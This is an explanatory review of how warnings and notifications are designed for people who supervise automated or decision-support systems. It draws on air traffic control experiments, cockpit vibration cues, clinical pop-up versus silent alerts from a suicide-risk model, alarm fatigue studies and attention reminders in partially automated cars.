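People see fine detail only within about two degrees of the point they are looking at, and peripheral vision begins at about five degrees. A French standard treats the area within 15 degrees as comfortable to view. A controller usually sits about 70 centimetres from a 66-centimetre radar screen, where that area is a circle with a radius of just under 19 centimetres. Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues point out in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* that people see information less well on the large parts of the screen outside that circle.

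Colour perception declines most in peripheral vision, because the cones, the cells in the eye that distinguish colours, become sparser away from the centre. People still recognise yellow fairly well there, but they perceive green very badly at 30 degrees from the centre of gaze. They detect movement and changes in brightness much better, and such changes tend to draw their attention involuntarily. Controllers' screens nevertheless rely mostly on colour to mark abnormal or risky conditions.

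Operators sometimes look directly at a critical change without noticing it because their attention is elsewhere. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. It is more likely when the task is demanding, when people are holding a lot in memory, or when they do not expect the event. The NSEEV model predicts whether people will notice a signal from four factors: its salience, the effort of turning to it, how much they expect it, and how much it matters. Designers can most easily change the salience and the effort.

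People are much more likely to notice a signal when they expect it. In *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2009), Hooey, Wickens and colleagues pooled 26 simulator and flight-test studies in which something unexpected happened, such as a warning light coming on or an aircraft appearing on the runway. Pilots missed 32% of these events, although all were clearly visible. They missed 48% of the first such events they met and 29% of later ones. Many were flying alone, and a second pilot might have caught some of the events. But a designer who tests a signal on people who know it is coming will probably overestimate how often they would notice it at work.

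### Five ways to mark an aircraft

In 2014, Imbert and colleagues tested five notification designs with 30 specialists from the French civil aviation research centre. Most were engineers and five were controllers. Each guided a simulated aircraft along a route for about 20 minutes, using menus to change its altitude and direction. Forty times, a notification appeared beside another aircraft at least 15 degrees away, and the participant had to click on that aircraft as soon as possible. Everyone saw each design eight times, for a total of 240 notifications per design.

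Since 1999, controllers had used the static text for less serious warnings and the blinking text for possible collisions. The other three designs were prototypes.

| Design | What appeared | Missed, out of 240 | Response | Accuracy on the main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Orange-red text | 20 | Slow | Higher |
| Colour-Blink | Blinking coloured text | 21 | Slow | Higher |
| Box-Animation | Coloured text, with four yellow chevrons pulsing around the aircraft's label | 0 | Fast | Higher |
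| Halo | Circles closing in on the aircraft, starting from the one being guided | 0 | Fastest | Lower |
| Shadow-Mask | The rest of the screen darkened and the aircraft's symbol shook | 0 | Fastest | Lower |

People took more than twice as long to respond to the two text designs as to the others, a difference of about three seconds on average. In that time, two airliners heading towards each other, each flying at 900 kilometres an hour, come 1.5 kilometres closer. Controllers have to keep aircraft at the same height at least 9 kilometres apart. The blinking text was no better than the static text, even though controllers depend on blinking text for the more urgent problem.

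Occupied attention seems a likelier cause of the misses than poor peripheral colour vision. If colour vision fully explained them, people should have missed more notifications the further away they were from the guided aircraft. Half of the notifications appeared more than 30 centimetres from the aircraft, and people missed 18 of those, compared with 23 of the nearer ones.

It is also unclear which features made the chevrons work. They moved, were yellow, covered a larger area than the blinking text, and changed speed in a way that made them seem to pop outwards. Imbert and colleagues think the size of the moving area and its changes of speed mattered most, but they would need to vary the features one at a time to find out.

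### Between missed and intrusive

Halo and Shadow-Mask were impossible to overlook, but people entered fewer instructions correctly with them. Accuracy was significantly lower with Shadow-Mask than with the chevrons or either text design, and significantly lower with Halo than with the chevrons or the blinking text. Participants complained that Halo cluttered a crowded screen. They found it hard to return to their work after Shadow-Mask, and thought it would work poorly with two alerts at once.

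Designers have to measure both how quickly people respond to a signal and how well they do their main task, because a signal should be noticeable without taking people away from work they need to finish. In the study by Imbert and colleagues, the two designs that drew the fastest responses also harmed the main task most. People did the main task as well with the blinking text as with the chevrons, so that measure alone would not have shown that the chevrons were better.

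That range depends on the situation. French controllers at some centres can shift the radar image to look ahead, which moves part of their own airspace off the screen. Chevrons around an aircraft hidden this way would be useless, but Halo's circles could still point towards it. Darkening the screen might be justified for an imminent collision, but by then the onboard collision-warning system should already be instructing the pilots.

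The experiment probably made every design look more noticeable than it would be in service. Notifications came every 30 seconds on average, and participants were told to prioritize them over the main task. That instruction may also have exaggerated the harm to the main task. Even a score of no misses in 240 notifications doesn't rule out a true miss rate as high as 1.2%, which would produce that result one time in twenty if each notification were an independent trial.

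### Mode changes in the cockpit

The automation on an airliner works in modes, such as climbing to a chosen altitude or holding it. It can change mode without a command from the pilots, because of a sensor reading or a rule its designers built in. The Royal Majesty's receiver made a similar change when it switched to dead reckoning. A display called the flight mode annunciator shows the current mode in a few letters, but pilots often fail to notice when the letters change.

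Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes two experiments on this problem. In both, flight instructors flew a desktop simulator of a modern cockpit and had to report mode changes they had not commanded, along with other events such as nearby traffic. Their workload ranged from letting the autopilot fly to managing the automation themselves.

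Mark Nikolic and Sarter compared the normal annunciator with two peripheral displays, a more noticeable version of the annunciator and a strip across the bottom of both monitors. Pilots detected significantly more mode changes with the peripheral displays, and they flew and spotted traffic just as well. But they still missed a considerable number when their workload was high. In a follow-up experiment, people noticed a light much less often when it appeared among moving objects of a similar colour. Such backgrounds are common on a modern flight deck, which may be one reason the pilots missed changes.

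Aaron Sklar and Sarter tried vibration instead. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that 21 instructors were split into three groups of seven, which had either the normal visual display, a vibrating device on the wrist, or both. Pilots with only the visual display noticed 83% of the mode changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. Pilots with the vibration responded to one kind of event in about two seconds instead of five, and to most others about a second faster. Vibration worked almost perfectly even when the pilots were busiest.

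Both experiments also tested whether pilots could tell two kinds of mode change apart without looking away from their work. The peripheral lights distinguished them by colour, and the vibration by whether it came on the inner or outer wrist. Pilots misidentified one of 576 changes signalled by light and seven of 168 signalled by vibration, or about 4%. Pilots could not misidentify a change they had missed, which slightly favours the lights in this comparison, but not enough to explain the difference. A designer might therefore use vibration to make pilots notice a change and colour to show which change it was.

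Pilots sometimes missed a vibration when they were using the arm with the device on it, for example to operate the aircraft's controls. The vibration of a real aircraft could also mask the signal, and a desktop simulator is poorly suited to measuring how often that would happen.

### A sense that the main task leaves free

Vibration may work well in a cockpit because pilots' eyes are already occupied. According to multiple resource theory, people combine two tasks more easily when each uses a different sense. Researchers disagree about whether this is because the brain has separate capacities for each sense or because people save time by not moving their eyes back and forth. Both explanations support sending a message through a sense that the main task is not using.

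In *Multimodal Information Presentation in Support of Timesharing and Effective Interruption Management*, Ho, Nikolic and Sarter tested this with 32 students who directed simulated air traffic on a screen. A flashing red box announced each interrupting task, which was to count fast pulses and ignore slow ones. The pulses were flashing circles, beeps in a headset or vibrations on the wrists.

| Type of pulse | Interruptions handled while still directing traffic | Average wait before starting a low-priority interruption |
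|---|---|---|
| Visual | 16.0% | 22.4 s |
| Sound | 37.5% | 14.7 s |
| Vibration | 37.1% | 15.7 s |

Students counted flashing circles, beeps and vibrations equally well when they did nothing else. When they also directed traffic, they made significantly more mistakes with the circles than with the beeps or vibrations. They seem to have expected this, since they put off the visual interruptions longest, and 31 of the 32 considered them the hardest.

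This result appears to conflict with Latorella's experiment, in which pilots did best overall when both the procedure and the interruption were visual. The tasks may explain the difference, because a written instruction stays on the screen until the pilot is ready for it, whereas the flashing circles disappeared and the students had to watch them continuously. Presenting a signal to a separate sense may therefore help most when people cannot go back to it. Controllers also spend much of their time listening to pilots on the radio, so touch may be the only sense their work leaves free.

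A peripheral cue can also convey how important an interruption is, which Woods listed among the conditions for judging an alert before turning to it. Hameed, Ferris and colleagues (2009), in *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*, gave 30 students a series of sums on a screen and interrupted half of them with a task in a simulated water system. Three lights near the sums, or three vibrating devices on the fingers, showed which part of the system needed attention. The cue pulsed once, five times or 15 times a second for low, medium or high importance, and lasted longer for longer tasks.

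The students noticed 99.2% of the lights and 99.2% of the vibrations, compared with 83.3% of the small exclamation marks, which carried no details. Their instructions were to switch at once for important tasks and never for unimportant ones, and they switched for 93.1% of the important tasks and 1.3% of the unimportant ones. The lights may have been noticed as often as the vibrations because they were only about six degrees from the sums and stood apart from everything else on the screen.

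Adding information also gave students more to misread. They identified the part of the system correctly 95.1% of the time, the importance 88.2% and the duration 83.1%, but got all three right only 70.7% of the time. That is close to the 70% expected if the mistakes were independent (0.951 × 0.882 × 0.831 ≈ 0.70). The students acted mainly on importance, so a designer could leave out the duration and lose little.

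### Cues for what a controller has missed

All these signals are meant to attract attention. A controller who has missed something important but not urgent may be better off finishing the current task first. For this situation, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson, in *Attention Support with Soft Visual Cues in Control Room Environments*, propose marking the item with a cue that works like a silent alert, which people notice only when they next look at that part of the display.

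The software would first use eye tracking, or the absence of action, to work out that the controller had probably missed an item. It would then change the item's symbol gradually, because a sudden change at the edge of vision might attract attention. Nylin and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a display that shows each possible conflict between two aircraft as a small square. The square's position shows how many minutes remain until the aircraft are closest and how close they will come. Over five seconds, the square changed colour, became opaque, grew by 30%, turned by 45 degrees or became a cross.

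Six air traffic controllers considered the turned square and the cross the most suitable. They thought the colour change was too subtle on a screen that already uses many colours, and the opaque square made the other conflicts look unimportant. Three operators who monitor shipping and two train dispatchers saw similar cues on their own displays and generally found them too weak. The shipping operators wanted something closer to an alarm.

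These were opinions about mock-ups, so there is no evidence yet that soft cues help people catch what they have missed. Nylin and colleagues also assumed that the software could already detect what a person had missed, which is a hard problem. *Vigilant Air Traffic Control* used eye movements to sort responses to visual warnings into correct detection and three kinds of failure, and its best model was right 74% of the time.

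If the software wrongly decides that a controller has missed a conflict, a soft cue does little harm compared with an alarm, because the controller only sees a slightly odd symbol at the next glance. The greater danger is that the controller never looks there, perhaps for the same reason that they missed the conflict. The controllers recognised this, since their scanning habits differ and some rarely use the conflict display. They suggested adding a second cue in a more central position as the conflict became urgent. This cue would not show what the controller had missed.

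### Matching the strength of a signal to its urgency

A cue that grows stronger needs rules about how strong it should be at each stage. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025), in *Signal Design Handbook*, set out detailed rules of this kind for air traffic control. They are anaesthetists at the University of Chicago who have studied hospital alarms, and the US Federal Aviation Administration paid for their work, although the views are their own. They divide signals into four levels:

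| Priority | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate danger, and the controller must act urgently | An imminent near-collision, an occupied runway |
| 2 | Risk of harm, and the controller must act soon | A predicted conflict between aircraft |
| 3 | Information, and the controller may need to act | A fault in a runway guidance beacon |
| 4 | A diagnostic message or equipment failure | A radar outage |

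The handbook's more specific rules include:

- Sound: an alarm should be at least 10 decibels louder than the background, or 5 decibels louder than any peak lasting 30 seconds, whichever is louder. Emergency signals should not exceed 115 decibels, and others should not exceed 90.
- Flashing: text should flash 20 to 60 times a minute and stay lit for 70% of each cycle, so that people can read it. A symbol without text can flash 120 to 300 times a minute.
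- Senses: a designer should never rely on a visual signal alone for an urgent hazard.
- Salience: only the most severe hazards should have the most noticeable signals, so that controllers meet them rarely.
- Silencing: this should work like a snooze button. The signal returns after a set time or when the danger becomes more urgent, and the screen keeps showing the condition in the meantime.

In a control tower with background noise of 60 decibels and peaks of 70, for example, the alarm would need to reach 75.

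Imbert and colleagues' experiment shows why the rule about senses matters. People missed 21 of 240 blinking text alerts, even though the text flashed 60 times a minute and stayed lit for 80% of each cycle, close to the handbook's recommendation. A sound or vibration might have reached them. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin note that nobody has used vibration in air traffic control and that it can startle people, so it would need testing first.

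Parts of the scheme look doubtful. A radar outage has the lowest priority, but controllers need to know about it at once if conflict alerts depend on the radar, as the Royal Majesty's alarms depended on its GPS receiver. The handbook also suggests a red square for the first level and a yellow triangle for the second, yet it cites a study in which people associated the triangle with the greatest hazard. Some of its advice on flashing is based on ratings of how hazardous a light seemed, but people may rate a signal as urgent without responding to it any better.

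Urgency can also determine when a signal starts. An American system that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead waits longer when it is less certain. As the handbook describes it, the warning time in minutes is

warning time = 10 + 10*p*

where *p* is the probability that the aircraft will come too close. The controller gets 20 minutes' notice of a certain conflict and 15 minutes' notice of an even chance. Some doubtful conflicts will resolve themselves during the delay and never reach the controller.

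Stronger signals will not help if most of them are unnecessary. One study cited in the handbook estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at the centres that control high-altitude traffic, and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low, needed no intervention. In some cases the controller had already dealt with the problem.

Facilities can switch off conflict alerts in places where the alerts are usually unnecessary. They then formally review 20% of the pairs of aircraft that would have set off an alert, and restore the alerts if a review finds one that was needed. If they choose the pairs at random, there is an 80% chance that a single dangerous case will not be reviewed. After five such cases, the chance that reviewers have seen none of them is still about one in three.

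## Pop-up and silent alerts from a suicide-risk model in clinics

Patient-record software can show clinicians different types of alerts and log how they respond, so clinics can compare pop-up and silent alerts during ordinary work. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee made this comparison using warnings from a statistical model that estimates how likely a patient is to attempt suicide.

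The clinicians' situation only partly resembled that of someone supervising an autonomous system. The model only made predictions, so they had no machine to watch or stop. If they ignored the warning, the visit went on as usual, whereas a drone whose supervisor ignores an alert may be flying into danger. Like supervisors, though, clinicians had to decide whether a machine's message was worth interrupting their work for, and the trial measured how the display affected that decision.

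### One warning, two displays

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) explains the reason for the project. About 77% of people who die by suicide have contact with a primary care provider in the year before their death, but asking every patient about suicide is not practical in every clinic. The model, called VSAIL, uses the diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographic details already in a patient's record to calculate the probability of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days.

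In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) report a six-month trial in three neurology clinics. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, carry a higher risk of suicide. The clinics had 7,732 visits during the trial. Whenever a patient checked in with a predicted risk of 2% or more, the software randomly assigned the visit to one of two displays. This happened at 596 visits (8%) by 561 patients. The alerts went to 71 clinicians, most of them doctors.

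The pop-up and the silent alert differed only in whether a window describing the patient's risk opened by itself. With the pop-up, the window appeared when the clinician next opened the patient's chart, and the clinician had to answer or dismiss it before carrying on. With the silent alert, an icon labelled "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a summary panel at the side of the screen. Hovering over the icon brought up the same window, and clicking on it gave the same options. The icon also appeared in visits with the pop-up, and stayed if the clinician dismissed the window.

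trials.co's *Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide (CDS_PS)*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists five possible responses. The clinician could fill in a standard questionnaire about suicide, agree to assess the patient in some other way, disagree and give a reason, report that someone had already assessed the patient, or dismiss the alert. Choosing either of the first two counted as a decision to assess risk.

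| | Pop-up | Silent alert |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented in the patient's record | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference this large. The rate of decisions to assess was about 11 times higher with the pop-up. Walsh and colleagues describe it as 18 times higher, but that figure is an odds ratio.

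The 42% is the share of visits in which doctors chose to assess the patient, although the medical center's announcement presents it as the share in which they did. A clinician could close the pop-up by agreeing to assess the patient later, and reviewers found a written assessment for only about half of the visits in which the clinician had made that choice or opened the questionnaire. Some clinicians may have asked about suicide without writing it down. Documented assessments were still about six times as common with the pop-up as with the silent alert.

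### Why clinicians seldom used the icon

The icon was easy to miss, and a clinician who noticed it had to hover and click to reach the options. Clinicians could ignore the icon without doing anything, but they had to make a decision even to dismiss the pop-up. Some may also not have known what the icon was for, as Walsh and colleagues could not tell whether clinicians had used the training materials sent by email.

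The trial cannot separate these explanations because the software's record of responses does not distinguish between what Latorella calls oblivious dismissal and intentional dismissal. To tell them apart, an experimenter could track clinicians' eyes or ask them after each visit whether they had seen the icon.

The silent alert seems to have done worse than no alert. Walsh and colleagues searched notes from the same months a year earlier for patients with similar predicted risk, and found a documented assessment for 64 of 832 visits, or 8%. The rate with the silent alert was 4%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance.

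One possible reason is how the assessments were counted. The 11 documented assessments in the silent group all came from the 12 visits in which the clinician had responded through the alert. If the count left out assessments by clinicians who didn't touch the icon, it understated how often patients in this group were assessed and overstated the pop-up's advantage.

Clinicians may also have come to rely on the pop-ups. The software chose a display for each visit, so the same clinician could receive pop-ups about some patients and icons about others. After seeing a few pop-ups, a clinician might have taken their absence to mean that a patient was not at risk, much as the Royal Majesty's officers had reason to wait for the loud alarm. But clinicians received only about four pop-ups each on average, which gave them little chance to form such a habit.

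### From assessing risk to preventing harm

In the 30 days after their visits, none of the 561 patients had a recorded suicide attempt, episode of suicidal thoughts, psychiatric admission or related emergency visit. The trial therefore cannot show whether the pop-up prevented any harm.

Surprisingly, the trial recorded no suicidal thoughts. When the medical center had earlier run the model without showing anyone its warnings, one in 23 flagged patients later reported such thoughts. The trial's registration puts the rate of suicide attempts at one in 271. At those rates, the trial should have had about 24 patients with suicidal thoughts and two who attempted suicide. Chance could easily explain the absence of attempts, but not the absence of suicidal thoughts.

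The model may have been less accurate in these clinics. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, tested it on 77,973 patients and found that its accuracy varied between clinical settings. Alternatively, patients may have had suicidal thoughts that never reached Vanderbilt's records, because they told nobody or sought help elsewhere. If the model mostly flagged people in no danger, clinicians did little harm by ignoring the icon.

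A trial large enough to measure whether pop-ups prevent suicide attempts would be hard to run. Suppose one in 271 flagged patients attempts suicide within 30 days, and pop-ups halve this rate. Researchers would need about 25,000 flagged patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These clinics would take more than 20 years to recruit that many at the rate of the Vanderbilt trial.

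The pop-up's success also depended on its rarity. Clinicians received an average of four pop-ups each in six months, less than one a month. Neurologists had also helped to design them. The registration describes a planned 18-month second phase in other specialties, which would be a better test of whether clinicians keep responding. Vanderbilt University Medical Center warned that pop-ups could contribute to alert fatigue, and Walsh said that health systems need to weigh the pop-ups' effectiveness against such downsides.

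### An alert during the visit or a message between visits

BETTER CARE-HF, a heart failure trial at a large New York health system, also found that an alert worked better than a quieter message, but the difference was much smaller. The trial concerned mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists, drugs that can prolong the lives of people whose hearts pump weakly. About two-thirds or more of eligible patients do not receive them.

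*Cluster-Randomized Trial Comparing Ambulatory Decision Support Tools to Improve Heart Failure Care* (2023) reports results for 2,211 patients who were eligible for the drug but not taking it. The researchers randomly assigned the patients' cardiologists to three groups of 60. One group saw an alert about the patient during the visit, another received messages between visits that each covered several patients, and the third worked as usual.

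*Building Electronic Tools To Enhance and Reinforce CArdiovascular REcommendations for Heart Failure* (Mukhopadhyay, 2025) describes the two designs and compares them by workload. The alert appeared at the top of the patient's chart, with the relevant facts in one place and an order already selected. The message stayed in the cardiologist's inbox until they deleted it.

| Patients newly prescribed the drug | Alert | Message | Usual care |
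|---|---|---|---|
| All cardiologists | 29.6% | 15.6% | 11.7% |
| Busiest third of cardiologists | 31.2% | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Other cardiologists | 28.2% | 19.6% | 14.8% |

The alert produced one extra prescription for every 5.6 patients, and the message one for every 25.6. Cardiologists who tried early versions gave some reasons why the message was less effective. One had ignored the messages because "there were so many patients on the list". Another wanted to know when each patient was coming in but would not look it up. A cardiologist who had read the message would also have had to remember it until the patient arrived.

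Without the alert, the busiest cardiologists prescribed the drug much less often than their colleagues did, but with the alert they prescribed it about equally often. They may have prescribed it less under usual care because they lacked time to check each patient's eligibility, which the alert did for them. This result is perhaps the most useful one for designers, who might expect busy people to ignore alerts.

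BETTER CARE-HF does not isolate the effect of interruption. The alert came when the cardiologist could act on it, covered one patient and included a prepared order, and any of these could have helped. A message that arrived just before the visit with the same order attached might have done much better than the one tested.

In the heart failure trial, the alert led to about twice as many prescriptions as the message, whereas Vanderbilt's pop-up led to 11 times as many decisions to assess as the icon did. Part of this gap may be because the heart failure trial counted new prescriptions however they came about, while Vanderbilt's main measure counted only responses made through the alert. The heart failure trial therefore gives a fairer idea of how much a quiet message can achieve, although its message was also quite different from an icon.

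### The cost of many alerts

In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, clinicians treating sinusitis took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge a pop-up. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% while the alert was hidden to 30% after clinicians began to see it. At seven seconds each, the 3,037 pop-ups took about six hours of clinicians' time, not counting the time they needed to resume their earlier work.

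Simple comparisons like this tend to overstate the benefit of alerts, because other things can change between the two periods. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a recent review, found that alerts improved prescribing in 50 of 56 studies that followed prescribing over time, but in only 8 of 13 randomised trials. Ten of the 13 trials did not report patient outcomes.

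The larger problem is the combined number of alerts. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 publications to develop a working definition of alarm fatigue. Frequent alarms, or alarms that need no action, overload health workers' senses and strain their emotions. The workers gradually become less responsive and may respond late or inadequately to an alarm that matters.

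Clinicians overrode an average of 79.8% of warnings about drug interactions in the studies combined in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025). The rate ranged from 55.4% to 95.7% across studies. The share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the average override rate is a poor measure of how many mistakes clinicians make.

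Clinicians who override an alert may still intend to act later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a pop-up about blood pressure in people with kidney disease. The pop-up appeared 1,243 times, and clinicians overrode it 742 times. In 88% of those overrides, they indicated that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that researchers seldom measure alert fatigue itself. Only one of 22 systematic reviews defined how to measure it, and that review used the number of alerts as a substitute. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. They also suggest that fatigue is more likely if people override all types of alert at similar rates, which implies that people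 no longer distinguish between the types.

Drug-allergy warnings fit that pattern. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports 101,492 such warnings in 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening. Fatigue is one possible explanation. Another is that many of the warnings concerned drugs the patient had since taken safely.

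Bedside monitors produce far more alarms than prescribing software. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices in adult intensive care units generate about 820 alarms per patient per day, and sometimes as many as 1,503. At the average rate, a nurse looking after two patients would get an alarm every 53 seconds. More than 80% of the alarms need no action. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a higher count of 950 to 987 a day but describes only 15.3% as false. Both percentages can be right, because a real drop in oxygen may set off an alarm but end within seconds, before anyone needs to act.

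Even so, staff may still respond quickly to serious alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish hospitals. The urban and academic departments had one every 30 seconds on average. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132 seconds. If the relationship found in the study holds over that range, an extra 120 alarms an hour would add about 1 second to the high-severity time and 25 seconds to the low-severity time.

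Staff therefore seem to have coped with heavy alarm loads mainly by letting minor alarms wait, which is sensible if the monitors rank severity correctly. But staff can confirm an alarm without attending to the patient. The comparison is also between busier and quieter periods, so it cannot show whether staff became less responsive over months or years.

Poor design adds to the number of alerts that clinicians learn to ignore. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a pop-up prompting hospital nurses to arrange a suicide consultation. An old diagnosis of depression unrelated to the patient's hospital stay could trigger it, and nurses could not order the consultation from it. Vanderbilt's pop-up, by contrast, contained the questionnaire that clinicians were meant to complete.

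Hospitals may also have little incentive to remove such alerts. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital follow regulations or respond to safety incidents, while the people who received alerts wanted them to improve care. The administrators who could switch off an alert could therefore consider it successful even if nearly everyone overrides it.

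### When a forced stop delays treatment

If clinicians override too many warnings, a hospital can make some of them impossible or very difficult to override. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital whose software had three levels of alert. Reminders intercepted 1.0% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and mandatory stops 96.9%. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the force of the alert does not explain the whole difference. A mandatory stop also intercepts nearly everything it flags, whether or not the software is right.

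In 2006 and 2007, a team led by Brian Strom at the University of Pennsylvania tested a nearly mandatory stop on prescribing two drugs together. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, can strengthen its effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding. The trial included 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals. When clinicians in one group tried to prescribe both drugs, the software blocked the order, and they usually had to call the pharmacy to get past the block. The other group followed the hospitals' standard practice.

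Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that clinicians did not order the drug within ten minutes of 57.2% of the alerts in the blocked group, compared with 13.5% in the other group. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had received treatment late, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. None of the four was harmed.

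The block worked as intended on most orders, and those four patients were the exceptions. It appeared 194 times, and the difference between the groups implies that it stopped about 85 orders that clinicians would otherwise have placed again, or one delayed treatment for every 21 orders stopped. If a delay is as dangerous as the bleeding the block is meant to prevent, the block does more good than harm only if more than one in 21 of those orders would have caused such bleeding.

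The balance would improve if clinicians could quickly override the block for a patient who needed both drugs at once. Vanderbilt's pop-up left this kind of decision to clinicians, who had to respond to it but could dismiss it. A block suits an order that is almost never right, and even then the hospital needs someone who can lift it immediately, at any hour.

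## Warnings for drivers who supervise partial automation

Under partial automation, a car steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches, but the driver must keep watching the road and take over as soon as the car makes a mistake or meets something it cannot handle. The car keeps moving while the driver works out what a warning means. SAE International, which sets standards for the car industry, calls partial automation Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Volvo's Pilot Assist are Level 2 systems.

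Partially automated cars give two kinds of warning. An attention reminder appears when sensors suggest that the driver has stopped supervising, for example because nobody is applying force to the steering wheel. A request to intervene, or takeover request, appears when the system reaches a limit, such as when it can no longer detect the lane markings.

A reminder can sound needlessly when an attentive driver holds the wheel too lightly, and fail to sound when a driver holds it firmly while reading a phone. The car can issue a request to intervene only if it detects the problem, so the driver gets no request if the car fails to recognise a stopped lorry. Reminders are therefore meant to keep drivers ready for hazards the car doesn't detect.

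### Three interfaces in a traffic jam

*Supporting the changing driver's task* (van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016), a study at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, compared three ways of warning a driver. The 37 participants, aged 20 to 64, sat in a mock-up car in front of wide screens and supervised a traffic-jam assistant that drove at up to 50 km/h. The researchers told participants that they were responsible for the car, but encouraged them to use a tablet for news or music when they thought it safe. Participants did not see the warning signals beforehand.

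Each interface had a soft warning, which drew attention to a possible hazard, and a hard warning, which was a request to intervene:

| Interface | Soft warning | Hard warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | A beep | A louder rattle |
| Icons | The beep and a picture behind the steering wheel | The rattle and a picture with an instruction |
| Lighting | The beep and yellow light at the side of the windscreen or window nearest the hazard | The rattle, red light along the bottom of the windscreen and two vibrations in the front of the seat |

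In three of the six scenarios, the driver needed to pay closer attention because the car approached a busy combined on- and off-ramp, another vehicle overtook illegally on the right, or the traffic sped up to around the assistant's 50 km/h limit. In the other three, the driver had to act because the car in front braked hard, a neighbouring car cut in and braked, or the car in front changed lanes and left the assistant with nothing to follow. Participants experienced each scenario twice, with a different interface each time.

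| | Sound | Icons | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a hazard alert given without sound | Not tested | 9 of 22 (41%) | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| Crashed in the two braking scenarios | 7 of 48 (15%) | 6 of 47 (13%) | 10 of 49 (20%) |
| Took over when the car in front changed lanes | 9 of 23 (39%) | 14 of 25 (56%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Average time to take over | 4.3 s | 4.9 s | 5.3 s |
| Participants' first choice | 6 | 9 | 19 |

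Lighting made people much more likely to notice the silent alert, the only statistically significant difference in performance in the table. The lighting's position may have helped as much as the light itself, since 13 people said the steering wheel hid the icons. The researchers also paused the simulation to test situation awareness. At the ramp, people with the lighting perceived more of the traffic than people with the icons. When a car overtook on the right, nearly everyone noticed it with all three interfaces, but only 50% to 58% foresaw that they might have to take over.

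The researchers had expected the lighting and vibration to help most in an emergency, but crashes were most common with them. That could easily be chance, because with about 48 trials per interface, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in crashes from 15% to about 40%. Still, 21 participants complained about how the lighting interface got their attention, mostly because of its hard warnings, and five said those warnings had frightened them. Vibration had worked well for Sarter's pilots, so surprise may have been the problem here. In interviews, six people called the vibration irritating, and seven found the light annoying, especially when it was red. The red light and the vibration always came together, so the experiment cannot show whether either of them made people drive worse.

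The takeover times include only people who took over, so the fast average for sound leaves out the 14 of 23 who did not.

Participants divided 15 points among the interfaces and gave sound significantly fewer (3.5) than icons (5.6) or lighting (6.0). The researchers recommended lighting for supervision but could not recommend any of the three for intervention. Participants had to act about six times in 45 minutes, so the results are weak evidence about a driver who has not needed to act for months.

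### From a message to a slowing car

Many cars start with a mild reminder and strengthen it if the driver does not respond. AAA Foundation's *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (2022), a review of 96 articles, recommends this approach for takeover requests too, with alerts that grow more intense as time runs out. A gentle start limits annoyance and the risk of startling the driver into swerving. Sound or vibration has to follow a visual message, because a driver who is looking elsewhere will not see it.

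Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, used owners' videos to work out the approximate sequence in Teslas of around 2017:

1. A grey message on the instrument display instructed the driver to hold the steering wheel.
2. Two seconds later, the edge of the display began to pulse white, faster and faster.
3. At 15 seconds, the car beeped twice.
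4. At 25 seconds, it beeped four times.
5. At 30 seconds, it beeped continuously, began to slow down and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.
6. At 37 seconds, the hazard lights came on.

At 110 km/h, a car travels about 460 metres before the first beep and more than 900 metres before it starts to slow down. The sequence is therefore far too slow to warn of a particular hazard and can only discourage inattention beforehand.

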